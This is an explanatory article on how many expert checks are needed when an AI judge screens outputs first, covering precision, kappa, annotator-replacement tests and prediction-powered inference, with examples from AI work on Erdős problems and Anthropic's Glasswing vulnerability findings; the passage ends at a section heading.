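# How many expert checks are needed when a cheap AI judge screens outputs first

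## Many outputs, a cheap judge and few expert checks

AI systems produce proofs, answers, bug reports and transcripts of their own work much faster than qualified people can read them. Organisations that need to know which of these outputs are sound often have a cheap learned model, the judge, score every output, and then have human experts check a small number. Medicine has long worked this way, with an inexpensive test for everybody and a costly one for those it flags, and much of the vocabulary comes from there. Today the judge is usually a language model, sometimes the same one that wrote the outputs. The open questions are how many outputs the experts have to check, which ones, and how often they must recheck the judge itself.

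### Seven hundred open problems

Google DeepMind faced these questions in December 2025, when a team there spent eight days running an AI agent, Aletheia, on unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom catalogues these problems on a public website, which then listed 700 as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team could not feasibly have evaluated an answer to every problem, so they first filtered the answers with an AI verifier.

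The verifier is one of three parts of the agent described in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). A generator writes a solution, the verifier looks for flaws and a reviser amends the text. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a preset limit on attempts. The agent works in ordinary mathematical prose, with no formal proof checker. The team made verification a separate step because the model could find flaws in a finished answer that it had missed while writing it.

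The verifier passed 212 answers. A group of mathematicians, most of them working outside their specialty, reviewed these quickly, accepting some noise in their judgments, and narrowed them to 27 for a smaller group of specialists to check. Twelve of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the remaining 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 correctly answered an unintended reading of the problem, often a trivial one.

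Eight of the 13 turned out to have solutions in the existing literature, which left five that seemed new: two full solutions and three partial ones. The team had earlier counted nine. The experts spent longer searching the literature and working out what each problem was supposed to mean than checking the mathematics.

The verifier's success rate therefore depends heavily on the standard used. Of the gradable answers it passed, 31.5% were technically correct, but 6.5% met the standard the team cared about. Feng and colleagues report no human check of the other 488 problems, so their figures don't show how many sound solutions the verifier rejected.

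The run is still unusually informative because the team published its failures along with its successes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI successes in mathematics are announced but failures are not, so the public doesn't know how many attempts the successes came from.

AI has become much better at mathematics since December 2025. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes frontier systems as superhuman at solving open problems. Its leading example is the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved on 20 November 2026. In October, OpenAI released full or partial results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of these came with a complete proof in Lean, a language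 in which a computer can check every step.

Proofs of that kind save experts much of the work, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues noted four days after the release that nobody had yet done so. In the Erdős run, a mismatch between the statement and the intended problem spoiled 50 of the 63 correct answers. The other 58% of OpenAI's results (about 216) still needed readers for at least part of the argument. Formalising everything also takes a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that the standard Lean library did not yet contain.

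### An invented pool of 10,000 outputs

The Erdős figures leave out the rejected answers, so an invented example is more useful for defining terms. Suppose a laboratory has a pool of 10,000 outputs, and 200 of them are truly good, meaning they are what the experts are looking for, such as a correct proof or a real software flaw. The base rate, the share of the pool that is truly good, is then 2%. An expert who checks an output gives it an expert label. The example treats these labels as the truth, although real experts make mistakes and disagree with one another.

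The judge's sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it rejects. Suppose the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity is 90%. The judge then passes 160 of the 200 good outputs and rejects 40. Of the 9,800 bad outputs, it rejects 8,820 and passes 980. The outputs it passes are the shortlist, and the rest are the rejects.

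| | Truly good | Truly bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist (judge passes) | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Rejects (judge screens out) | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Whole pool | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of the shortlist that is truly good: 160 out of 1,140, or 14%. Many people find this surprisingly low for a judge that is right about 80% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones. The reason is that bad outputs outnumber good ones by 49 to 1, so that a 10% error rate among the bad produces six times as many passes as an 80% success rate among the good. In symbols, with base rate p, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp,

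precision = p·Se / (p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)) = 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098) ≈ 0.14.

Recall is the share of all good outputs that reach the shortlist, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. It equals the judge's sensitivity because the shortlist consists of everything the judge passes. Sensitivity describes the judge, while recall describes the result of screening a particular pool.

A judge's precision on one pool is a poor guide to its precision on the next, because precision also depends on the share of outputs that are good. If 20% of the pool were good, the same judge would pass 1,600 good outputs and 800 bad ones, and precision would rise from 14% to 67%. This effect may help explain why Aletheia's accuracy varied so much between tests. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng and colleagues report that 98.3% of the solutions it returned to Olympiad-level problems were correct. On a set of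 PhD-level exercises the figure was above 82%, and the agent returned solutions to fewer than 60% of them. On open Erdős problems it was 31.5%. Harder problems produce fewer correct answers, which lowers precision even if the verifier is just as accurate. The verifier probably also performs worse on research problems, since errors in research arguments are subtler, and the underlying model differed slightly between the tests. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to separate these causes.

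Overall agreement with experts is an even worse guide. The judge in the example gives the right verdict on 8,980 of the 10,000 outputs, or 89.8%. A judge that rejected everything would be right on 98% of them but would miss every output that should be accepted.

Many judges give a graded score instead of a simple pass or fail, and statisticians then often summarise their quality with R², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the expert labels. It runs from 0, when the scores have no linear relation to the labels, to 1, when they predict the labels perfectly. One can also compute it for a judge that only passes or rejects, by scoring a pass as 1 and a rejection as 0. If q is the share of the pool that the judge passes, 11.4% in the example, then

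R² = p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)² / (q(1 − q)) ≈ 0.095.

So the judge's verdicts account for less than a tenth of the variation in the expert labels. If half the outputs in the pool were good, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an R² of about 0.49. A graded score may do better than a yes-or-no verdict because it separates near misses from hopeless cases. A judge with a low R² can still be quite useful for finding good outputs, but its R² affects how many expert labels it can replace.

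### Four goals for the same budget

A laboratory's review budget, n, is the number of expert labels it can afford. Whether n is large enough depends on what the laboratory wants to learn, and people who discuss "validating" or "spot-checking" AI outputs often have different aims.

The laboratory may want to estimate a rate, such as the share of the pool that is good. A simple random sample of n outputs estimates it with a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. If p is 2% and the laboratory wants to be within one percentage point, it needs about 750 expert labels without any help from the judge. Pool size has little effect on this number, so a pool of a million outputs would need about as many labels as a pool of 10,000.

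Finding one good output takes far fewer expert checks. An expert who reads the shortlist in random order will need about seven checks on average to reach a good output, and 20 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Without the judge, the average would be about 50 checks, and a 95% chance would take nearly 150. The shortlist's precision is what matters here, because the 40 good outputs among the rejects are no loss to someone who needs only one.

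The 40 good outputs the judge rejects are a serious loss to somebody who needs all 200. Reading the whole shortlist takes 1,140 checks and yields 160 good outputs, about one for every seven checks. The rejects contain only about one good output in every 220, so finding the rest takes far more checks per output. To be certain they have found them all, experts must read nearly everything, and the judge then saves almost no work. The number of checks needed also grows in proportion to the pool, unlike the number needed to estimate a rate.

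A laboratory may instead want to show that it missed almost no good outputs, without finding each one. That requires experts to label a large random sample of the rejects. Even if the rejects included 40 good outputs, a random sample of 100 would more often than not contain none of them. Reading more of the shortlist does not help with this goal.

These purposes compete for the same expert hours. If experts checked 300 outputs chosen at random from the shortlist, they would find about 42 good ones and get a fair estimate of the judge's precision, but they could not estimate its recall. Checking 300 from the whole pool instead would turn up about six good outputs and give the base rate with a margin of roughly 1.6 percentage points. The Erdős team had people check only the answers that the verifier had passed. This was sensible for a team looking for solutions, but it means nobody can calculate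 the verifier's recall from the published figures.

### The shortage of expert time

In practice, the number of expert checks available can be small compared with the number of outputs. A current example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offers its models to security researchers, who use them to find flaws in widely used software. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's running count had reached 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source programs. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these, about one in six, and Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, had reported more than 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviewed. In less than four weeks, the number of candidates had grown by 8,000 or 9,000 and the number reviewed by a few hundred.

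Software maintainers also have a backlog. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that had reached maintainers. Anthropic counted 629 patched out of 5,087 reported. By either count, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in eight. Writing and releasing a patch takes time even when nobody doubts the flaw is real, so the gap between candidates and reviews measures the scarcity of expert checks better than the patch backlog does.

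The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but this doesn't show that the remaining 31,590 hardly need checking. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the rate includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic also gives priority to more severe flaws, so the reviewed findings are probably not a random sample of the candidates. Results at a single project can be very different. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. This is a small sample from one project, and maintainers may apply a stricter test than security firms do. Still, the 94.2% figure would be much more reassuring if the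 reviewed findings had been drawn at random from the candidates.

There are five main views on how to spend a budget that covers expert checks on only a small fraction of the outputs. The cheapest approach is to test the judge carefully against experts once and then rely on its verdicts. Another is to keep paying for expert labels on a random sample and use the judge's scores to make the resulting estimates more precise. A third is to send experts the outputs on which the judge is least certain, on the grounds that a label adds little information when the judge is already confident. People who mainly want discoveries tend to favour checking outputs from the top of the judge's ranking down until the money runs out. Those who worry most about what the judge has missed would reserve part of the budget for a random sample of the rejects.

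## Validating the judge once and then relying on it

Validating a judge once and then relying on it is already common practice. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) criticises the usual procedure, in which researchers collect expert ratings on whatever sample is convenient, calculate an agreement statistic, and treat the judge as a valid replacement once the statistic clears a threshold.

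This approach is attractive because expert labels are expensive and the judge's verdicts cost almost nothing. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a price of up to $500 an hour for an expert oncologist's labelling and assumes five minutes per text. At those rates, expert labels for the whole hypothetical pool of 10,000 outputs would cost about $417,000, while a validation sample of 100 would cost about $4,200.

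Experts also disagree with one another, so a judge shouldn't have to match them every time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that the judge only has to be a better option than recruiting one more person. By that standard, judges can do well even on subjective questions. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts and several language models rate supportive conversations on 21 dimensions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, median agreement was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the judge and the experts. If a second expert would match the first no better than the judge does, paying for the second expert probably adds little.

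### Agreement and chance

The simplest statistic is the agreement rate, r, the share of outputs on which judge and expert give the same verdict. Estimating a rate near 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 expert labels. The trouble is that two raters who almost always say "bad" will agree most of the time even if neither has read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the expert passes a share p of the outputs and the judge a share q, their verdicts would agree by chance on a share c = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and

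kappa = (r − c) / (1 − c).

The invented pool shows how much the correction matters:

| | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge on the invented pool (2% good) | 89.8% | 87.1% | 0.21 |
| Same judge, if half the pool were good | 85.0% | 50.0% | 0.70 |
| Judge that rejects everything, invented pool | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0 |

The useless judge has the highest agreement rate and the lowest kappa. But kappa also depends on the base rate. The judge in the top two rows has the same sensitivity and specificity in both, yet its kappa more than triples when good outputs become common. A laboratory that measures a kappa of 0.70 on a balanced test set therefore can't assume it will hold on a pool where good outputs are rare.

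For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, or the intraclass correlation. The intraclass correlation treats each rating as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the text, an effect of the rater and random noise, and measures how much of the variation comes from the texts. Some versions ignore the rater's effect, so a judge that scored every text exactly one point too high would get a perfect value, as it would with an ordinary correlation.

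### Comparing the judge with a left-out human

None of these statistics has an agreed pass mark. Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test instead compares the judge with individual people. At least three people label the same random sample of 50 to 100 outputs. The researcher sets one person aside and compares how well that person and the judge match the remaining people on each output. Let f be the share of outputs on which the judge matches the remaining people at least as well as the left-out person does, and h the share on which the left-out person matches them at least as well as the judge does. A paired t-test checks whether f is larger than h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. The researcher repeats this for every person, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the judge if it passes this test against at least half of them.

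Suppose that on 100 outputs the judge does better than the left-out expert on 10, worse on 15, and equally well on 75. Then f is 0.85 and h is 0.90. With an allowance of 0.2 the judge wins (t = −3), but with 0.1 it does not (t = −1). Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more to replace and are more reliable. The test is therefore most lenient towards the judge when the human annotators are experts.

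In the paper's own trial, at least one of six models passed on nine of the ten datasets. With the larger allowance, the best judge usually began to pass before 100 outputs, and before 50 in half the datasets. With the smaller allowance, it typically needed 100 to 150. At least three people label each output, so 100 outputs require at least 300 expert labels.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the test, drops the requirement that the same people label every output, which large projects can rarely meet. It repeatedly resamples the outputs, draws three human labels for each, and measures how much the three disagree. It then replaces one human label with the judge's and measures again. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, the replacement raises disagreement by less than a tenth. About 100 outputs were often enough here too. Across 18 models and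 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings, or 95 when each judge used its best prompt. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

One of the datasets, of everyday images, has known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the judges that pass the test are accurate. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for the test, though recognising everyday objects is very different from checking a proof. The results also weaken the argument from expert disagreement. On a dataset about loneliness, where no judge passed, the human raters agreed almost perfectly, at 0.90, and swapping in even the best judge cut agreement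 to 0.61.

When good outputs are rare, a judge can also pass the original test without recognising any of them. Suppose three experts who always agree label 100 random outputs from the invented pool. About two will be good. A judge that rejects everything will match the experts on the other 98, so f is 0.98 and h is 1, and it will pass easily with any of the recommended allowances. Calderon and colleagues met a milder case in a dataset of machine-written summaries, where experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A small model, Mistral-v3, passed on consistency because it also gave mostly top scores, although its ratings barely correlated with the experts' across the whole dataset. They suggest reweighting the labels to correct for the imbalance. The newer test would fail the judge that rejects everything, because that test corrects for chance and its margin shrinks to zero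 when experts agree perfectly. But no statistic can make up for missing cases, and about one in eight random samples of 100 would contain no good outputs.

### Choosing which outputs the experts label

Other researchers have tried to get a reliable agreement figure from fewer labels. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues derived a bound on the number of labels needed to estimate the intraclass correlation within a chosen margin of error, with a chosen probability. The bound assumes that ratings follow a normal distribution, which pass-or-fail verdicts do not.

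With one judge and one expert, a standard approximation puts the 95% margin of error at about 1.96 × (1 − ρ²)/√n, where ρ is the true intraclass correlation and n is the number of labels. If ρ is 0.7, 100 labels give a margin of 0.10 and 25 labels give a margin of 0.20. Small samples can be even less informative when agreement is weak. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), an evaluation of emotional support from language models, two experts rated 60 items. On the hardest dimension, their kappa was 0.40 with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, a range that includes both almost no agreement and quite good agreement.

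Choosing carefully which outputs experts check narrows the uncertainty somewhat. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues compared seven sampling methods and found that clustering worked best. It groups similar outputs so that the sample can cover the different kinds, and it improved the estimate by up to 31% when labels were scarce. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related approach for AI judges of search results.

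Metric Match uses other language models to choose which outputs experts label. The judge and several other models score every output, and the researcher calculates how closely the judge agrees with the other models overall. A program then draws 20 random subsets of the size the laboratory can afford to have labelled and picks the one where this agreement is closest to its overall level. The researcher hopes that the judge's agreement with experts on that subset will also be close to its overall level.

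Unell, Boneh and colleagues tested their method for choosing which outputs experts should label, using budgets of 5 to 50 labels on sets of 300 outputs. Compared with random selection, it reduced the average error by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. In the medical example, 25 labels matched the accuracy of 50 and saved $1,041.67. The benefit is less dependable for a laboratory that validates its judge only once, because the method came closer to the truth than random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials. The method also uses agreement between models to predict agreement with people, which fails where the models share an error that experts would catch.

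### What 90% agreement permits

Suppose the validation goes well, and the laboratory knows for certain that judge and experts agree on 90% of outputs. The judge's pass rate can still be badly wrong. Every disagreement is either a false pass, where the judge passes a bad output, or a false rejection, where it rejects a good one. If these make up shares a and b of the pool, then

a + b = 1 − r, and the judge's pass rate minus the true rate = a − b.

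When false passes and false rejections are equally common, they cancel out and the judge's pass rate is correct. If all the errors are false passes, the judge overstates the pass rate by its full error rate, 1 − r. If all are false rejections, it understates the pass rate by the same amount. With r = 0.90 and a true pass rate of 50%, the judge could therefore report anything from 40% to 60%.

When good outputs are rare, we should expect most of the judge's errors to be false passes, because nearly all the outputs it could get wrong are bad. In the invented pool, false passes make up 9.8% of the outputs and false rejections 0.4%. The judge passes 11.4% of the pool when only 2% is good, an overstatement of 9.4 percentage points. If all its errors were false passes, the overstatement would be 10.2 points. A laboratory that relied on this judge would overstate the share of good outputs almost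 sixfold, yet it could truthfully report that the judge agrees with experts about 90% of the time.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove this bound in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* and apply it to comparisons between models. The judge may overrate one model by 1 − r and underrate another by the same amount, so its ranking of the two is guaranteed to be correct only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), or 20 percentage points at 90% agreement. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so the judge would need to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time.

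A judge's bias often depends on the model it is marking, which can change the ranking, whereas a constant bias would shift every model's score equally. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to mark ten leading models of 2024 on a standard knowledge test, on which Llama itself answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its marks substantially reordered the models. Those models are old, but the bound is arithmetic and applies equally to today's.

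### Agreement that varies by dimension

A judge can also do much better on some questions than on others, which an average doesn't show. Kumar and colleagues' median weighted kappa was 0.60, but the values ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did best at recognising whether a supporter encouraged the other person to elaborate and worst at recognising whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. Each kappa is based on only 50 conversations, so some of the spread is noise, but noise is unlikely to explain all of it.

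Some of the variation comes from the questions themselves. Agreement between experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, and the judge tended to do well where experts did, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two sets of figures. This supports replacing experts with the judge, since a question on which experts can't agree probably needs rewriting before anyone automates it. The explanation fits less well for the weakest dimension, dismissed emotions, where pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51 and the judge reached 0.17. A laboratory checking a companionship chatbot would presumably care more about dismissed emotions than about most other failures.

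The comparison with experts also makes the judge look slightly better than it is. Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's rating. The warning about averages in *What Users Cannot See* applies here too: a judge can agree with a combined rating more than two experts agree with each other, even if it is no better than they are.

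Later judges also agree with experts more on some criteria than on others. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) reports that an open model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 0.58 on six of the same dimensions, equal to the best pair of experts. Its lowest score was 0.35, on dismissed emotions, though this was still better than Gemini's. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examines replies to users showing signs of psychosis. A majority vote of three judges reached a kappa of 0.74 against the human consensus, but kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

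### Validating each dimension separately

Defenders of substitution can reasonably answer that a laboratory can validate the judge on each dimension and rely on it only where it passes. Calderon and colleagues recommend this, after finding that their models could assess colour in images of skin lesions but struggled with shape. *Trust or Escalate* proposes another safeguard, accepting a judge's verdict only when the judge is confident. A laboratory could then send the remaining cases to experts.

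Separate validation makes the plan much more credible but uses up much of the saving. Kumar and colleagues needed 3,150 expert ratings for 50 conversations on each of 21 dimensions, and the alternative annotator test at 100 outputs per dimension would take 6,300. An expert can rate several dimensions in one reading, so the hours grow more slowly than the ratings. Even so, there is pressure to use cheaper raters. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reports respectable intraclass correlations of 0.60 to 0.81 from a validation on 50 to 200 items per dimension, with three to six raters. The raters were trained students, and the paper cautions against reading the figures as agreement with clinicians.

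The laboratory also has to know in advance which differences between outputs, such as their subject, affect the judge's accuracy. A judge validated on algebra and number theory may fail on geometry, and nobody will find out if the validation didn't separate the subjects. Even a careful validation may no longer hold when the outputs or the judge change. Sending the hard cases to experts helps, but the laboratory then has to keep paying them indefinitely, which gives up the main advantage of validating once.

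Kim's most practical objection is that laboratories discard the expert labels once the judge has passed validation. If experts label 100 outputs drawn at random from the invented pool, those labels alone will usually estimate the share of good outputs to within about three percentage points. The judge's pass rate is off by 9.4 points, and having it score more outputs does not reduce that error.

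## Keeping a random expert sample and using the judge to sharpen it

Experts label a random sample from every pool. The laboratory uses their labels to estimate what share of the outputs experts would pass, and uses the judge's scores only to make that estimate less noisy. If it instead used expert labels to validate the judge once and then reported the judge's scores, it would have to decide whether the judge was good enough to replace the experts. A better judge saves more expert labels, but even a poor one doesn't bias the estimate.

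### An old survey method

Statisticians developed this design long before language models existed. In 1938 Jerzy Neyman described two-phase sampling, in which a survey collects cheap information from a large sample and expensive information from a small part of it. In 1970 Aaron Tenenbein applied the idea to classification, using a cheap but fallible method to classify every item and an accurate, expensive one to classify some of them again.

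*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) brought the approach to machine learning. The method assumes nothing about how the model works or how accurate it is. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that for an average it is algebraically identical to a method survey statisticians published in 1976, a link the 2023 paper also mentions. The newer work extends it to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients and supplies convenient software. A laboratory that only wants a pass rate can rely on fifty years of survey theory.

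### Building the estimate

The judge first scores every output in the pool, and the laboratory averages the scores. In the invented pool of 10,000, where 2% of outputs are good, the judge passes 11.4%. Experts then label n outputs chosen at random. For each of these, the laboratory subtracts the judge's score from the expert label, counting a pass as 1 and a rejection as 0. The average of these gaps estimates the judge's bias, and adding it to the first average gives the corrected estimate:

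estimate = average judge score in the pool + average (expert label − judge score) in the sample.

Suppose experts label 500 outputs and pass 12, while the judge passes 62 of the same 500. The average gap is −50/500, or −10 percentage points, so the estimate is 11.4% − 10% = 1.4%.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the laboratory repeated the random sampling many times. Over those repeats, the average gap in the sample would match the gap in the whole pool, which here is 2% − 11.4%. Adding this to 11.4% gives 2%. The judge's pass rate is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels even if the judge passes everything or tosses a coin.

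This argument holds only if the sample is random, so it doesn't cover the convenience samples common in validation studies. The same judge must also score both the sample and the rest of the pool. Mozer points out that companies often update their language models without notice. If one version scored the labelled outputs and another scored the rest, the measured gap may not apply to the whole pool.

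An unbiased estimate can still be a bad one. In the example, the expert labels alone give 12/500, or 2.4%, which is closer to the truth than 1.4%. This will happen often with such a judge, because the estimate is only as steady as the gaps it averages. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of these gaps when the judge only passes or rejects. With base rate p, judge's pass rate q, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, it is

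(1 − p)(1 − Sp) + p(1 − Se) − (q − p)² ≈ 0.093.

The expert labels themselves have a variance of p(1 − p), or about 0.020. A laboratory that applied the correction in this simple form would therefore need nearly five times as many expert labels as one that ignored the judge.

### Giving the judge the right weight

The remedy is to scale the judge's contribution down. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) rewrites the estimate with an adjustable weight, λ:

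estimate = average expert label in the sample + λ × (average judge score in the pool − average judge score in the sample).

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. Any weight fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, because the difference in brackets averages zero over random samples. The best weight is the slope of the line that predicts expert labels from judge scores. This slope is the covariance of the labels and scores divided by the variance of the scores. For a judge that only passes or rejects, it equals the share of good outputs in the shortlist minus the share in the rejects. In the invented pool that is 14.0% − 0.5%, or about 0.136.

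The judge passed 12.4% of the 500 sampled outputs but 11.4% of the pool, so the sample happened to contain slightly too many promising outputs. The weighted estimate corrects for this by lowering the experts' 2.4% by 0.136 percentage points, to about 2.3%. This adjustment is small and sensible, whereas the simple correction moved the figure by a full percentage point.

In practice the laboratory has to estimate the weight from the same scarce expert labels. The PPI++ paper proves that, in large samples, the weighted estimate is never less precise than the labels alone. It can do worse in small samples, as Eyre and Madras (2024) found in *Regression for the Mean*. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated that, for normally distributed data, the correlation between judge and expert must be at least 1/√(n − 2) before the judge helps, where n is the number of expert labels.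 A judge with an R² of 0.10 therefore needs about 12 labels. Estimating the weight and the pass rate from the same labels also introduces a slight bias and tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. A laboratory can avoid both problems by choosing the weight on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, and swapping the halves, but this raises the minimum to about 24 labels.

These limits matter little to a laboratory with several hundred labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 labels for each system evaluated. Thirty is a reasonable minimum when passes and failures are both common, but it is too few when good outputs are rare.

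Experiments on real texts also show why the weight matters. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had three language models annotate three collections of social-science texts and combined the results with a few hundred human judgments. On a collection of online comments labeled for hate speech, the simple correction was less accurate than human labels alone for two of the three models. When Wang and Li instead used the human labels to learn how to adjust the models' probabilities, the results were more accurate than human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and collection.

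Wang and Li mainly studied whether to keep the probability that a model gives to each category or only its top choice. With the simple correction, keeping the probabilities reduced the error by between 3.4% and 20.8%. Because error shrinks with the square root of the number of human labels, a 20.8% reduction is equivalent to needing roughly 37% fewer labels. With the learned adjustment, the reduction was only 0.6% to 4.1%. Storing the probabilities costs almost nothing, so a laboratory might as well do it even for the smaller gain.

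### How many labels a judge replaces

Planning starts from the target sample size, n*, which is the number of expert labels that would give the wanted precision with no judge at all. If σ² is the variance of the expert labels, the average of n* labels has a variance of σ²/n*. The judge's scores split this variation into two parts. A share R² is predictable from the scores, and because the judge has scored all N outputs, the laboratory can average this part over the whole pool. The remaining share, 1 − R², shows up only in the n outputs that experts label. With the best weight, the two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

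σ²/n* = R²σ²/N + (1 − R²)σ²/n.

Dividing by σ² gives

1/n* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n, and so n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N).

Kim derives this result from the theory of missing data, treating the labels experts didn't supply as missing values. In one of Kim's examples, the judge has an R² of 0.7 and the goal is to match the precision of 200 expert labels used without a judge. If the judge scores 2,000 outputs, 65 expert labels are enough. If it scores only 400, the experts must label 93.

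The number of expert labels cannot fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 in Kim's example, however many outputs the judge scores. Scoring more outputs reduces only the first part of the variance, which soon becomes negligible. It also saves more expert labels when the judge is good. With a target of 100, doubling the scored outputs from 200 to 400 cuts the expert labels from 33 to 25 if R² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if R² is 0.1.

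The next table applies the formula to a case where a laboratory wants to estimate a pass rate near one half to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Without a judge, this takes 385 labels.

| R² | Expert labels if the judge scores 1,000 outputs | If it scores 10,000 | If it scores an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 159 | 119 | 116 |
| 0.5 | 239 | 197 | 193 |
| 0.2 | 334 | 311 | 308 |
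| 0 | 385 | 385 | 385 |

With 10,000 scored outputs, the laboratory is within four labels of the minimum in every row. To get better precision from the same number of labels, it needs a judge with a higher R². How high R² gets on the strongest models' outputs is a separate question.

These figures assume the pool is a sample from a longer stream of similar outputs. A laboratory that cares only about these 10,000 outputs needs slightly fewer labels, 115 instead of 119 in the first row, because it knows the pool's average judge score exactly. Mozer considers the difference negligible when the pool is much larger than the sample, though the two figures apply to different questions.

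Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, reach the same rule of thumb, that a judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by a share of roughly R². They also show that when judge and expert both give yes-or-no verdicts and the sample is random, no other unbiased method can use the judge's verdicts to save more labels in large samples. With graded scores, the saving can be somewhat larger if a curve predicts the expert labels better than a straight line does. The saving can also be larger if some outputs are given a higher chance than others of being sent to an expert.

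### When good outputs are rare

The judge in the invented pool has an R² of only about 0.10. Estimating the base rate to within one percentage point therefore takes about 690 expert labels with the judge, compared with about 750 without it, a reduction of less than a tenth. If half the pool were good, the same judge would have an R² of 0.49 and would reduce the number of labels needed for a five-point margin from 385 to 199.

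When good outputs are rare, false passes make up nearly all the judge's errors, so the laboratory should focus on reducing them. Raising the judge's sensitivity from 80% to 100% would lift R² only to 0.15, and the laboratory would still need about 650 labels. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would lift R² to 0.49 and reduce the number of labels needed to about 400. Someone who needed to find every good output would prioritize sensitivity instead.

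People disagree about whether a judge this weak is worth using. Kim argues that even a modest R² reduces the human work, and the formula supports this. Arawjo advises aiming for an R² of at least 0.4 and giving up on the judge below 0.2. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge at 0.4 made each label worth about 1.6 labels without the judge on average, while in the worst case at 0.2 the gain was only 6%. The answer probably depends on what else the judge is for. If the laboratory has already scored the pool to produce a shortlist, it can save 60 labels without extra work. Building and testing a judge just for this purpose could easily use more than 60 labels.

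### How many outputs to have the judge score

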